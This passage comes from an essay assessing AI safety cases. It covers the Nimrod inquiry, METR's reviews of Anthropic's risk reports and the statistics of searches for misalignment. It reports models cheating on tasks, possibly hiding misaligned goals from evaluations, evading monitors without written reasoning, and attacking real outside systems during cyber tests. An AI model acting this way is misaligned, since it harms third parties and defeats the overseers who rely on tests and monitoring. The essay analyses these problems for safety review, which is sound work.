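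In practice, the claims are seldom independent. One mistaken belief about how attackers work could make several of them false at once. The chance that all five claims are true would be 95% if they were either all true or all false, and 75% if no two could be false at the same time. For twenty claims, that chance could be anywhere from 0% to 95%, so a reviewer can learn little about it from the individual probabilities without also knowing how the claims are related.

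A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong, so the probability that it is safe may be higher than 77%. If the system were safe in half the cases where the argument failed, that probability would be about 89%. But a reviewer would have no obvious way to check whether half is the right share.

Separate pieces of evidence for the same claim can increase confidence instead. The test described earlier, which safe systems pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones 20%, raised a listener's confidence from 80% to 95%. Passing a second, independent test of the same quality would raise it to 99%. If the second test has the same blind spot as the first, it may add nothing. Defence Standard 00-56 calls for diverse evidence so that an error in one piece does not invalidate the whole argument.

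In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods for calculating confidence and showed that they could produce implausible results. However the claims are related, reviewers should still be no more confident in an argument than in the weakest claim it depends on.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no fire suppression system. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

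The judge Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry that published the Nimrod Review in 2009. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes its findings that the Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers". The people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. According to the Review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the safety case work became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise".

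Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped write the safety case and few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the one that proved fatal, were still open or poorly controlled.

Haddon-Cave traced the accident to poor design changes, decades of fuel leaks that people had come to accept, an ageing aircraft, heavier use and budget cuts. The safety case did not cause the fire, but it was the best opportunity to find the danger. He thought such documents had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security.

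The inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had earlier heard similar complaints. A former railway inspector told it that auditors tended to check whether a company was following its safety case, but seldom whether the safety case was any good. Anthropic's promised yearly review has the same limitation.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable". He recommended making them much shorter, giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major part in writing them, and renaming them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. He also wanted the armed services or their regulator to write them instead of the manufacturer. AI developers already write their own documents, but this differs from the in-house work he recommended, because a developer selling a model is closer to the position of BAE Systems than to that of the air force whose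 crews were at risk.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it is not, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She wanted engineers to try to show how the system could be unsafe instead, because they are then more likely to find its faults.

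The bias can make good evidence almost worthless. Suppose that a developer runs ten independent tests like the one above and reports only one that its model passed. An unsafe model passes each test 20% of the time, so it has an 89% chance of passing at least one. A safe model is almost certain to pass at least one. The reported pass should then raise a reader's confidence that the model is safe from 80% to only 82%, instead of 95%. The developer may not intend to mislead anyone, since its staff may sincerely believe that the nine other tests were badly designed.

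Defenders of safety cases reply that good practice already includes a search for faults. Defence Standard 00-56 requires contractors to identify all credible hazards, as far as is reasonably practicable, and to investigate any data that may refute the safety case. It also lets the ministry decide whether to appoint an independent safety auditor. *Assurance Case Guidance*, from SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, has a chapter on avoiding bias. But these replies mostly describe what people should do, so they don't answer Leveson's point about what people tend to do when their employer wants to hear that a product is safe.

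Independent challenge is therefore the stronger reply. Clymer and colleagues propose that reviewers should consider a "risk case" alongside the safety case, effectively putting the AI system "on trial". Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that British defence authorities considered and rejected them. They are right about the history, but Haddon-Cave proposed a single document under a new name, whereas Clymer and colleagues want a second document that argues the opposite side. The defence authorities' decision shows little about whether a second document would work.

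An opponent also needs access to the evidence. If the developer does not disclose the nine other tests, even a determined critic may have nothing to put in the risk case.

Another reply is that a safety case should be kept up to date. Defence Standard 00-56 requires contractors to maintain it throughout their contract and to correct it when experience proves it wrong. ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the ministry's current guidance, calls for updated reports at milestones that include user trials, production and entry into service. This gives engineers several chances to notice an early mistake. For AI, Buhl and colleagues recommend updates at regular intervals and after events such as the discovery of a new jailbreak. For instance, if a developer predicts in its safety case that a model will refuse 99% of dangerous requests, it should compare that figure with the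 model's refusal rate in use.

### Have AI researchers misunderstood safety cases?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins and colleagues, March 2026) argues that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice. Clymer's and Buhl's groups both justify the method partly by its use in other industries. If AI developers do something substantially different, the method's record in those industries no longer supports what they do.

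Their main complaint is about timing, because most AI safety cases concern the decision to release a finished model. In aviation, engineers reduce danger from the first design onwards, and tests are only part of the case. The paper argues that an aircraft is safe because of its engineers' decisions, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A developer could similarly explain what it removed from a model's training data, why it chose its training methods and which dangers remained.

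This criticism matters for frontier AI because companies use models internally before releasing them, so a safety case that begins at release may come too late. Buhl and colleagues do recommend starting the safety case during development, and Goemans and colleagues expect later cases to cover training decisions. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge some of this but find it underdeveloped. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before certain training runs continue, which would partly address their criticism.

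The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers can calculate the load a wing will bear, but AI developers cannot yet calculate how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations. They depend heavily on tests of the finished model, partly because they have little other evidence. Feakins and colleagues accept that many numerical methods from older industries may not work for such unpredictable systems.

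The paper also finds a flaw in the cyber template. Goemans and colleagues place evidence directly under the claim about novel attacks without an argument to connect them, which leaves a gap in the reasoning. Monitoring and an emergency plan show that the developer might respond to a new kind of attack. To show that the risk is acceptable, the developer must also argue that it would respond before the attack did serious harm. Goemans and colleagues list the possibility of a late response as a defeater but do not answer it.

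Other objections concern definitions. Clymer and colleagues define catastrophe by example, citing thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes a hazard only when it could do that much harm, and who decides. In older industries, safety engineers record the hazard first and then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Applied to AI, this practice would let engineers track a fault that looks minor today but could become dangerous in a more capable model.

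Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative safety case covering two dangers: a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that deceives its developers about its aims. They organise the evidence for each danger by development, release and later use. For weapons, a developer would first address the dangerous information in its training data, then train the model to refuse harmful requests, and add further protection because that training is imperfect. Somebody must then formally accept the remaining risk. The sketch shows more clearly who made which decision, but it does not solve the problem of measuring the remaining risk.

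### The BIG argument

Ibrahim Habli, who also worked on *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and other University of York researchers developed the BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded". They want a safety case to weigh safety against other values such as privacy and fairness, connect its technical and social arguments, and use established safety engineering. They also want it to cover the whole system in which people use an AI model, because harm depends on the setting as well as the model.

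One example is a satellite that uses AI to detect wildfires. The system has to detect 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures in the area, locate each within 200 metres and alert the emergency services within three hours. It must also raise no more false alarms than the current service, which averages 52 a month. The engineers derived these figures from two dangers: firefighters could miss a real fire or go to one that doesn't exist. An outsider can see why each requirement is there and check whether the system meets it.

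The developer of a general-purpose model can't write such a list, because it doesn't know all the ways people will use the model. In the BIG approach, the developer would make a case about the model's general abilities and safeguards, and a hospital or airline would make its own case for the system it builds around the model. This division of work is sensible when such an organization builds the system, but it helps less when someone uses an ordinary account to plan an attack, since nobody will write a safety case for that use. Adding ethics and social effects also makes a safety case longer, and Haddon-Cave found that length was one reason people didn't read safety cases.

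### Evidence that safety cases prevent accidents

Safety cases have been used for six decades, but there is little good evidence on whether they reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues, who support the method, acknowledge that industries adopted it because it seemed sensible, not because studies had shown that it worked. Buhl and colleagues also find little empirical evidence, though they report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective. The practitioners' opinion is some evidence, but many of them write safety cases for a living, and the people who worked on the Nimrod safety case also thought the aircraft was safe.

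Major accidents are too rare for a simple comparison of accident rates before and after safety cases are introduced. Suppose an industry has one major accident every ten years on average, then introduces safety cases and has only one in the next twenty years. Even if safety cases had no effect, there would be a 41% chance of seeing one accident or none in that time. Governments also tend to introduce safety cases after a disaster, along with new regulators, equipment and training, so it is hard to tell which change made the difference.

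Researchers could learn more quickly by planting known errors in a set of AI safety cases, such as a missing risk model or a badly run test, and counting how many the reviewers find. They could give a second group of reviewers the same evidence without the structured argument. If both groups missed the same errors, developers would have less reason to spend months writing the argument.

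## Evidence strong enough for the claim

A reviewer can find serious faults in a developer's evidence and still believe the conclusion. When METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, it therefore asks three separate questions about each major claim. METR used them in October 2025 for the pilot report on sabotage, and has kept them since:

1. Adequacy of information: has the developer explained its evidence clearly, or left gaps that it could easily fill?
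2. Analytical rigour: does the reasoning support the claim, and is the developer's confidence in it justified?
3. Agreement: do the reviewers believe the claim, given the evidence in the document and anything they know from elsewhere?

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 12 out of 40 on a chemistry quiz and concludes that the model cannot help anyone make a chemical weapon. A reader might find the score clear, think a quiz is poor evidence about weapons, and still believe the conclusion because stronger models have failed to provide that kind of help.

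### A survey of 16 employees

In February 2026 Anthropic said there was a "very low" risk that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not replace even an entry-level researcher at the company, let alone automate a whole field.

Anthropic had designed tests to support this kind of argument. A model that fails at scaled-down research tasks can't do a researcher's job, so a low score rules out the danger. A high score is inconclusive because the job also takes planning, judgement and weeks of unsupervised work. Opus 4.6 mostly scored high. It scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks, where Anthropic needed a score below 0.6 to rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. On another task, it sped up low-level code 427-fold with experimental tools. Anthropic estimates that a human expert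 would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. In the model's system card, the company called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model".

Anthropic could no longer use the tests for this purpose, so it relied mainly on its survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

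Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It had reason to, because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. It reported that all five had either judged the model against an easier or different threshold, or lowered their assessment of it on reflection. In the Risk Report, it wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

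That sentence was inaccurate. METR learned during its review that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be so, but it still leaves 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one who gave no usable answer. METR (2026) called this a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR also published an updated review that assumed Anthropic would correct the count, but it recommends that readers use the original.

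A correct count would not have made the survey much stronger, because its lowest answer, "unlikely", covered everything below 50%. If all 15 had put the chance at 40%, they would still have ticked "unlikely", and few people would call a 40% chance "very low".

Anthropic has a margin that these figures don't include, since replacing one junior researcher is much easier than automating a whole field. If only 1 in 20 models that could replace a junior researcher could also automate the field, a 40% chance of the first would mean a 2% chance of the second. But Anthropic gave no such estimate, so a reader can't tell how large the margin is.

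The follow-up added a bias because Anthropic checked only the answers that implied more risk. Suppose 4 of 16 people think the model meets the threshold and 12 think it doesn't, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. Six people will say yes, three of them by mistake. If Anthropic questions only those six, it will correct the three mistakes and report three people in favour, missing the fourth, who said no by mistake. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think they involved strong pressure, but it thought people might feel more pressure to play down the risk in a conversation than on a form.

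The form may have nudged people the same way. In the label for the table containing the crucial question, Anthropic asked for capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". At the top of the form, it told staff that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level. Anthropic also had not decided in advance how many positive answers would change its mind. It said only that it would expect "many" for a model at the threshold, and the first count was 5 out of 16.

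METR also doubts that people are good at judging how AI affects their own work. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The trial is a reason to give little weight to both the developers' estimates and those of Anthropic's staff. It gives no reason to think that the staff underrated Opus 4.6, because the developers erred in the opposite direction.

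Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the reasoning. Anthropic's claim covers research in any field, but its evidence is about AI research, which Anthropic treats as an early warning for other fields. METR thinks this is probably right but wants an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence comparing how soon AI begins to automate different sciences. METR also objects that AI could greatly speed up progress without fully automating research. The survey lends this some support, since the median respondent estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 100%, though computing power limits how much this speeds up AI progress.

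### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the case for it

METR agreed that the risk was very low but called the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this". With that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the model's uneventful months in public use.

This outside evidence appeared only after the model's release, so it can't have justified the rating when Anthropic gave it. Anthropic may have had better reasons than it published. It privately gave METR an analysis of how staff used its models, further capability results and examples of the model's mistakes, and METR counted these as meaningful evidence that the risk was lower. This private material still wasn't enough without the outside evidence, and other readers of the report didn't have it.

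This matters even if the risk really was very low, because Anthropic will have to make the same judgement about stronger models. If the next model could replace an entry-level researcher, and each employee thought this 40% likely, the same survey would again produce a unanimous "unlikely". The company would learn that its method had failed only after relying on the result.

METR's written verdict shows this problem more clearly than its grades do. For the first two questions, METR marks each claim as "sufficient" or as having "significant" or "critical" issues. In 2025 it called the middle grade "non-critical". The table compares its grades for the main conclusion of three reports.

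| Anthropic's conclusion | Information | Reasoning | METR's agreement | Did the report's evidence support the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4 is very low (October 2025) | Non-critical issues | Non-critical issues | Agree | Yes, in METR's view |
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible (March 2026) | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agree | Partly; METR would have been less confident without the model's record in public use |
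| Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low (updated review, 2026) | Sufficient, if Anthropic corrects the count | Significant issues | Agree | No |

The grades make the report with inadequate evidence look no worse than the other two, because METR calls an issue critical only if it is severe enough to make the reviewers disagree with the report's key conclusion. Once outside evidence had convinced them that the conclusion was right, hardly any flaw in Anthropic's argument could count as critical. METR acknowledges that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have marked some issues as critical if Anthropic had not supplied enough. The grade for reasoning therefore depends partly on whether the reviewers believe the conclusion for other reasons. METR could fix this by adding a separate grade for whether the report alone would convince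 a reader.

### The review of the Opus 4.6 Sabotage Risk Report

Anthropic's policy at the time required an argument about misalignment for any model above the threshold for automated research. Anthropic wasn't sure that Opus 4.6 was below that threshold, so it wrote such an argument in the Sabotage Risk Report. This cautious response to weak evidence gave outsiders a far more detailed argument to examine.

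For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR first graded the report's 11 February version. Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR graded the revision it received on 3 March. Anthropic's case relies on four general claims about dangerous goals, meaning harmful aims that a model pursues consistently across many situations. METR found the information sufficient for all four claims in both versions, so the table omits that grade and gives only the other two.

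| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning, February | Reasoning, March | Agreement, February | Agreement, March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Its current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals | Significant issues | Sufficient | Mostly agree | Agree |
| 2. Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree | Agree |
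| 3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment | Significant issues | Significant issues | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| 4. Opus 4.6 is too limited at unwritten reasoning and long plans to do ambitious harm easily under present monitoring | Significant issues | Significant issues | Agree | Agree |

METR could easily accept the second claim, which only describes what Anthropic found. The finding is good evidence of safety only if the third claim is true, and METR was still uncertain about that claim after the revision.

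METR's main worry was evaluation awareness, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than in real use. Anthropic had generated new test scenarios for each run and set up honeypots, staged situations that might tempt a misaligned model, for instance by asking it to monitor another copy of itself that was misbehaving. New scenarios stop a model from memorising the test, but it can still notice that the situation is artificial. METR expected models to notice, and wanted Anthropic to investigate how often this happened and how it changed their behaviour.

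When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that awareness of being tested was not yet distorting the tests much. The modest increase is reassuring about the behaviour the researchers measured, but the effect may be larger for rarer and more serious behaviour.

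METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in quite the same way. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more than 10% of the time. Cheating on a test is much less serious than sabotaging a company, and METR didn't treat the cheating as strong evidence of dangerous goals. But if the assessment missed some mild problems, it may also have missed worse ones.

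For the fourth claim, Anthropic needed evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do, and it again relied mainly on the 16-person survey. METR didn't think the survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. It also criticised the report for making few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could manage, such as that it would fail at a particular kind of three-day engineering project.

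Anthropic had also not measured how well the model could reason without writing its thoughts down after being trained to do so. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 sometimes evaded monitoring with its written reasoning switched off, and METR expected that Opus 4.6 could too. METR still agreed with the fourth claim as a whole.

A correction can lower a reviewer's concern about a model while raising doubts about the developer's testing. For example, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's skill, but slightly more inclined to think Anthropic's other experiments had undetected problems.

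### What Anthropic changed

The revision of 3 March resolved two significant issues and six minor ones. The first significant issue was that Anthropic had focused on reinforcement learning as the source of misalignment, when a model might also pick up bad goals from its initial training text or from worked examples. After Anthropic addressed this, METR raised both its grades for the first claim. The second was that Anthropic had not said clearly enough which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. METR dropped that objection but still found too few testable predictions about long tasks.

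Most of the smaller changes filled in missing steps or results. In February, for instance, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 had performed too poorly on one test of rare, deliberate misbehaviour for it to trust the result, but did not give the model's score. It told METR that the score was low, and the objection was gone by March. METR (2026) expected the public version of the report to follow the revised draft.

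Anthropic could not fix most of the remaining problems by rewriting the report. It would have needed new experiments to find out how evaluation awareness affected its results or to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and it revised the report in about three weeks. The drop in objections shows that Anthropic improved its argument, but it is not evidence that the model was safer in March than in February. METR reached the same overall conclusion in both reviews, which Anthropic had the power to veto.

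Evidence about what models can't do has become harder to find. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August report that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". In 2025, METR accepted the company's case on Opus 4 partly because that model was unreliable at complex tasks taking more than tens of minutes. Nine months later, Anthropic could no longer say that of Opus 4.6.

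### Other developers' evidence

In a 2025 analysis of evaluation reports, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic failed to explain why strong results indicated safety. He also argued that they did not try hard enough to draw out their models' abilities and shared too little for outsiders to judge how much this mattered. In METR's terms, the missing explanations are a problem with the reasoning, and the missing details are a problem with the information.

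xAI is an example of a developer that presented a result clearly without justifying the standard behind it. In November 2025 it reported that Grok 4.1 gave dishonest answers up to 49% of the time on the MASK test, just inside the 50% limit in its framework. Any reader can compare the two numbers. But xAI would need to explain why a model that is dishonest almost half the time on such a test is safe enough, and the limit does not explain itself.

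When a test became too easy, Google DeepMind added a harder one. In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company said the model had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older set of cybersecurity tests, enough to trigger its early warning. The model completed none of the 13 challenges in a newer set from start to finish, and the company concluded that it had not reached the critical level. This is better evidence than a staff survey, because a later model could solve the new challenges and overturn the argument. It also supports METR's view, from March 2026, that developers could still build tests that establish an upper limit on what their models can do. A sceptic would still want to know how closely the new challenges resemble real attacks and what score would count as dangerous.

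OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as above a threshold instead of showing that it is below it. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It later took a similar approach to Astra. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, but OpenAI's safety claim then depends on how well its safeguards work, and it published no pass mark for Astra's safeguards.

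### Why more open developers attract more criticism

Most of the faults in the staff survey came to light because Anthropic disclosed them. It published the original split of 11, 3 and 2 in the system card, and gave METR the questionnaire and an account of the follow-up. If a company wrote only "our experts judge the risk to be very low", readers could not tell whether it had done a survey, and nobody could find a miscounted answer. Similarly, Mowshowitz complains that in the August report Anthropic several times concedes versions of his objections without changing its conclusions. He could make that complaint only because Anthropic put its concessions in writing.

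Counting published criticisms can make the more open developer look worse. If critics can find 8 of the 10 flaws in one company's safety case but only 3 of the 30 in another's, because the second company publishes less, the first will look worse. Mowshowitz, in the first part of his review of Opus 4.6's system card, was alarmed that Anthropic had gone ahead on the strength of a staff survey, but added that "everyone else's system is worse than this one". That is one critic's opinion, and outsiders can't check it against what companies don't publish. Still, the absence of known flaws in a short document is not a sign of good evidence.

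A reporting standard can help by making omissions count against a developer. In August 2025 Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemistry and biology. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and wrote a three-page template for developers. A developer should explain, among other things, how a test relates to a real threat, how hard its staff tried to draw out the model's abilities, how well people do on the same tasks, and how the results led to its conclusion. If the developer leaves out the human comparison, readers can see that it is missing even if they don't know the figures.

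STREAM mainly improves the information readers get, and developers could follow it closely while still drawing a conclusion their evidence doesn't support. If Anthropic had published its whole questionnaire, with every first answer and follow-up, the survey would still have been too weak to establish that the risk was "very low". But any reader could have worked that out without relying on METR to ask for the questions.

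## When the evidence is that nothing was seen

As tests of what models can't do become less useful, developers have to rely more on evidence that their models behave well. Much of this evidence is negative, meaning that staff looked for signs of danger and found none. Its value depends on how likely they were to find those signs if the danger was there.

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous before anyone looks, and *s* the chance that a search would find the danger if it existed. Assume that the search never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model is dangerous anyway:

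*p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*)

When a search finds nothing, the probability that the danger still exists is the chance that it exists and the search misses it, divided by the total chance of finding nothing, whether or not the danger exists.

| Chance that the search finds a real danger (*s*) | Remaining probability if *p* was 1% | If *p* was 10% | If *p* was 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 10% | 30% |
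| 30% | 0.7% | 7.2% | 23% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Absence of evidence is some evidence of absence, unless the search could not have found anything, as in the top row. But a search that catches 30% of dangers is hardly better than one that catches none, and after any of these searches a developer could honestly report that it had looked and found no sign of danger.

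Doctors call *s* the sensitivity of a test. METR used the same word in March 2026 to describe its main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It doubted the sensitivity of the company's alignment assessment.

For an AI developer, *s* is the product of four probabilities: that someone records what the model did, that a person or another model examines the record, that the examiner recognises the dangerous act, and that the finding reaches someone who can respond. If these are 99%, 50%, 80% and 70%, *s* is about 28%.

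### The argument in Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's second company-wide report covers events up to 15 July 2026. Its misalignment section is mainly about two models, Mythos 5 and the slightly more capable Model 2. The section concentrates on "covered risk", meaning misalignment that arises without anyone intending it and leads to catastrophe by one of the report's eight routes. Anthropic divides this risk into three kinds:

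- **Known misalignment**, whose form and strength the company already has reason to expect.
- **Unknown pervasive misalignment**, which would appear across a broad range of situations, so that training or testing ought to reveal it.
- **Unknown context-dependent misalignment**, which would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for training and testing to miss.

Covered risk is the sum of the three, and for each kind

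risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

Anthropic supports its ratings of these terms with numbered claims.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
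| Unknown, context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low, allowing for the probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Two further claims deal with what the sum leaves out. Claim 7 is that the eight routes are sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an accounting identity, but doubts that it helps much when nobody can measure the terms. The formula still shows which part of the argument depends on having seen nothing. A clean record is good evidence against pervasive misalignment, which is easy to see by definition, but weak evidence against context-dependent misalignment, which is hard to see by definition. Anthropic claims less confidence about the context-dependent kind.

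Mowshowitz also objects to treating the context-dependent kind as much less dangerous, because the context might be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. Such a model could behave well in every test and badly in most of its real work, and Anthropic would still classify the problem as limited to narrow circumstances.

### Why so much depends on Claim 1

Claim 1 is that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", which Anthropic defines as the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it relies on. The claim supports the assumption behind several terms in the formula, though it is not a term itself. The assumption is that if a model were badly misaligned, Anthropic would probably have seen it.

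Anthropic has four grounds for thinking unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, its experiments in deliberately training models to misbehave, its review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. The record of earlier models and the alignment assessment are reassuring only if the models could not have hidden their faults, and both grounds fail if Claim 1 is false.

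For example, suppose a developer runs four checks, each of which finds half of all dangerous models. If the checks miss dangers independently, a dangerous model has a 1 in 16 chance of passing all four, and four clean results reduce a 10% probability of danger to 0.7%. But if there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model could hide from every check, its chance of passing all four rises to 25%, and the remaining probability of danger is 2.7%. More checks of the same sort could never bring that probability below 2.2%.

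The clean results also raise the chance that a model, if it is dangerous, can hide its misbehaviour, from 20% before the checks to 80% after it passes all four. This strengthens Mowshowitz's objection to the claim that harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated" (Claim 6), because a dangerous model that passed the checks could probably evade safeguards that depend on seeing misbehaviour.

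According to Mowshowitz, the evidence for Claim 1 is that Anthropic's models are poor at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their chain of thought, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively. Anthropic established this in tests, where a model with strong covert abilities might conceal them too. Testers can partly avoid this circularity by instructing or training a model to hide something as well as it can. A model with these abilities could then fail only on purpose, but the tests can't rule that out without other evidence.

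Anthropic disclosed other facts in the same report that count against a high *s*. Its training had exposed the models' chains of thought to grading, and a model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that graders like without changing what it does. In one instance, agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring, so the chance of seeing misbehaviour in that activity was close to zero. Anthropic also published Claude's review of the assessment, in which Claude raised the concern that training might have taught the models to do well on the alignment tests.

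Anthropic claims that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm, partly because a model would probably have to try many times to do serious damage inside the company. It argues that many of these attempts would happen where it was monitoring, that the monitoring would catch at least one, and that staff would respond. If each of 20 attempts independently has a 10% chance of being caught, the company has an 88% chance of catching at least one.

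The independence assumption fails if a model misbehaves only where nobody is watching. Repetition also helps less against irreversible threats, such as a model copying itself out of the company's control, because a single success may be enough. Anthropic addresses those threats in a separate argument. Mowshowitz finds that argument unconvincing and suspects that early signs of a serious attempt might look like the minor misbehaviour that staff already see and tolerate.

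Anthropic lists four limitations of its own. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, evaluation awareness may be more common, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Each of these three would mean that its searches are less sensitive than it thinks. The fourth is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make the good behaviour of earlier models a poor guide to *p* for the next one.

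### Why the rating rose

In its April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, its claims taken together still supported "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain.

Greater uncertainty is a good reason to raise a rating, even if nobody has found a new danger. Suppose a company puts *p* at 10% and thinks its searches would find 90% of dangers. After a clean search, it should put the remaining probability at 1.1%. If it then learns that the searches find only 60%, it should raise that figure to 4.3%, even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic had learned something similar in the weeks before it published.

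### What Anthropic found when it searched

OpenAI disclosed its Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began searching its own records two days later. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had found the first three break-ins by the next. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, for leaving the exercises connected to the internet.

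The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. The evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about three months, and staff found it within a day once they looked. The misbehaviour was not subtle, but Anthropic had not examined the records, and neither it nor Irregular knew that the machines were online. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything either, and Anthropic could not reach the third at first.

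That search missed the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 and went unnoticed for about seven months until Anthropic found it in August.

| Model | What happened | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 (January) | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | In four runs it attacked a real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | It wrote that the company was real, assumed the attack was part of the exercise, and continued |
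| Mythos 5 | It published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems, and then got into a security firm's database | It repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated, and continued |
| Internal research model | It broke into a company's application | It stopped after concluding that the target was real |

The first search had found three of at least four incidents. Anthropic then ran a much broader search of roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

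This is much stronger evidence than the July search, but its sensitivity is still uncertain. A search with only a 47% chance of finding each incident would find all four 5% of the time, so finding all four doesn't rule out a sensitivity that low at the usual 95% confidence level. The four were also an easy test, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like. Anthropic could learn more by hiding several hundred invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts. If it hid 300 and the search found them all, the rule of three would put the share the search misses below about 1%, at least for incidents like the invented ones.

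One observation of good behaviour can mislead as badly as a search that finds nothing. In July, Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop as one reason for "cautious optimism" that people could overcome this type of risk. It later reran the model from different points in the transcript, and in most of those runs it kept attacking, so the original outcome may have been luck.

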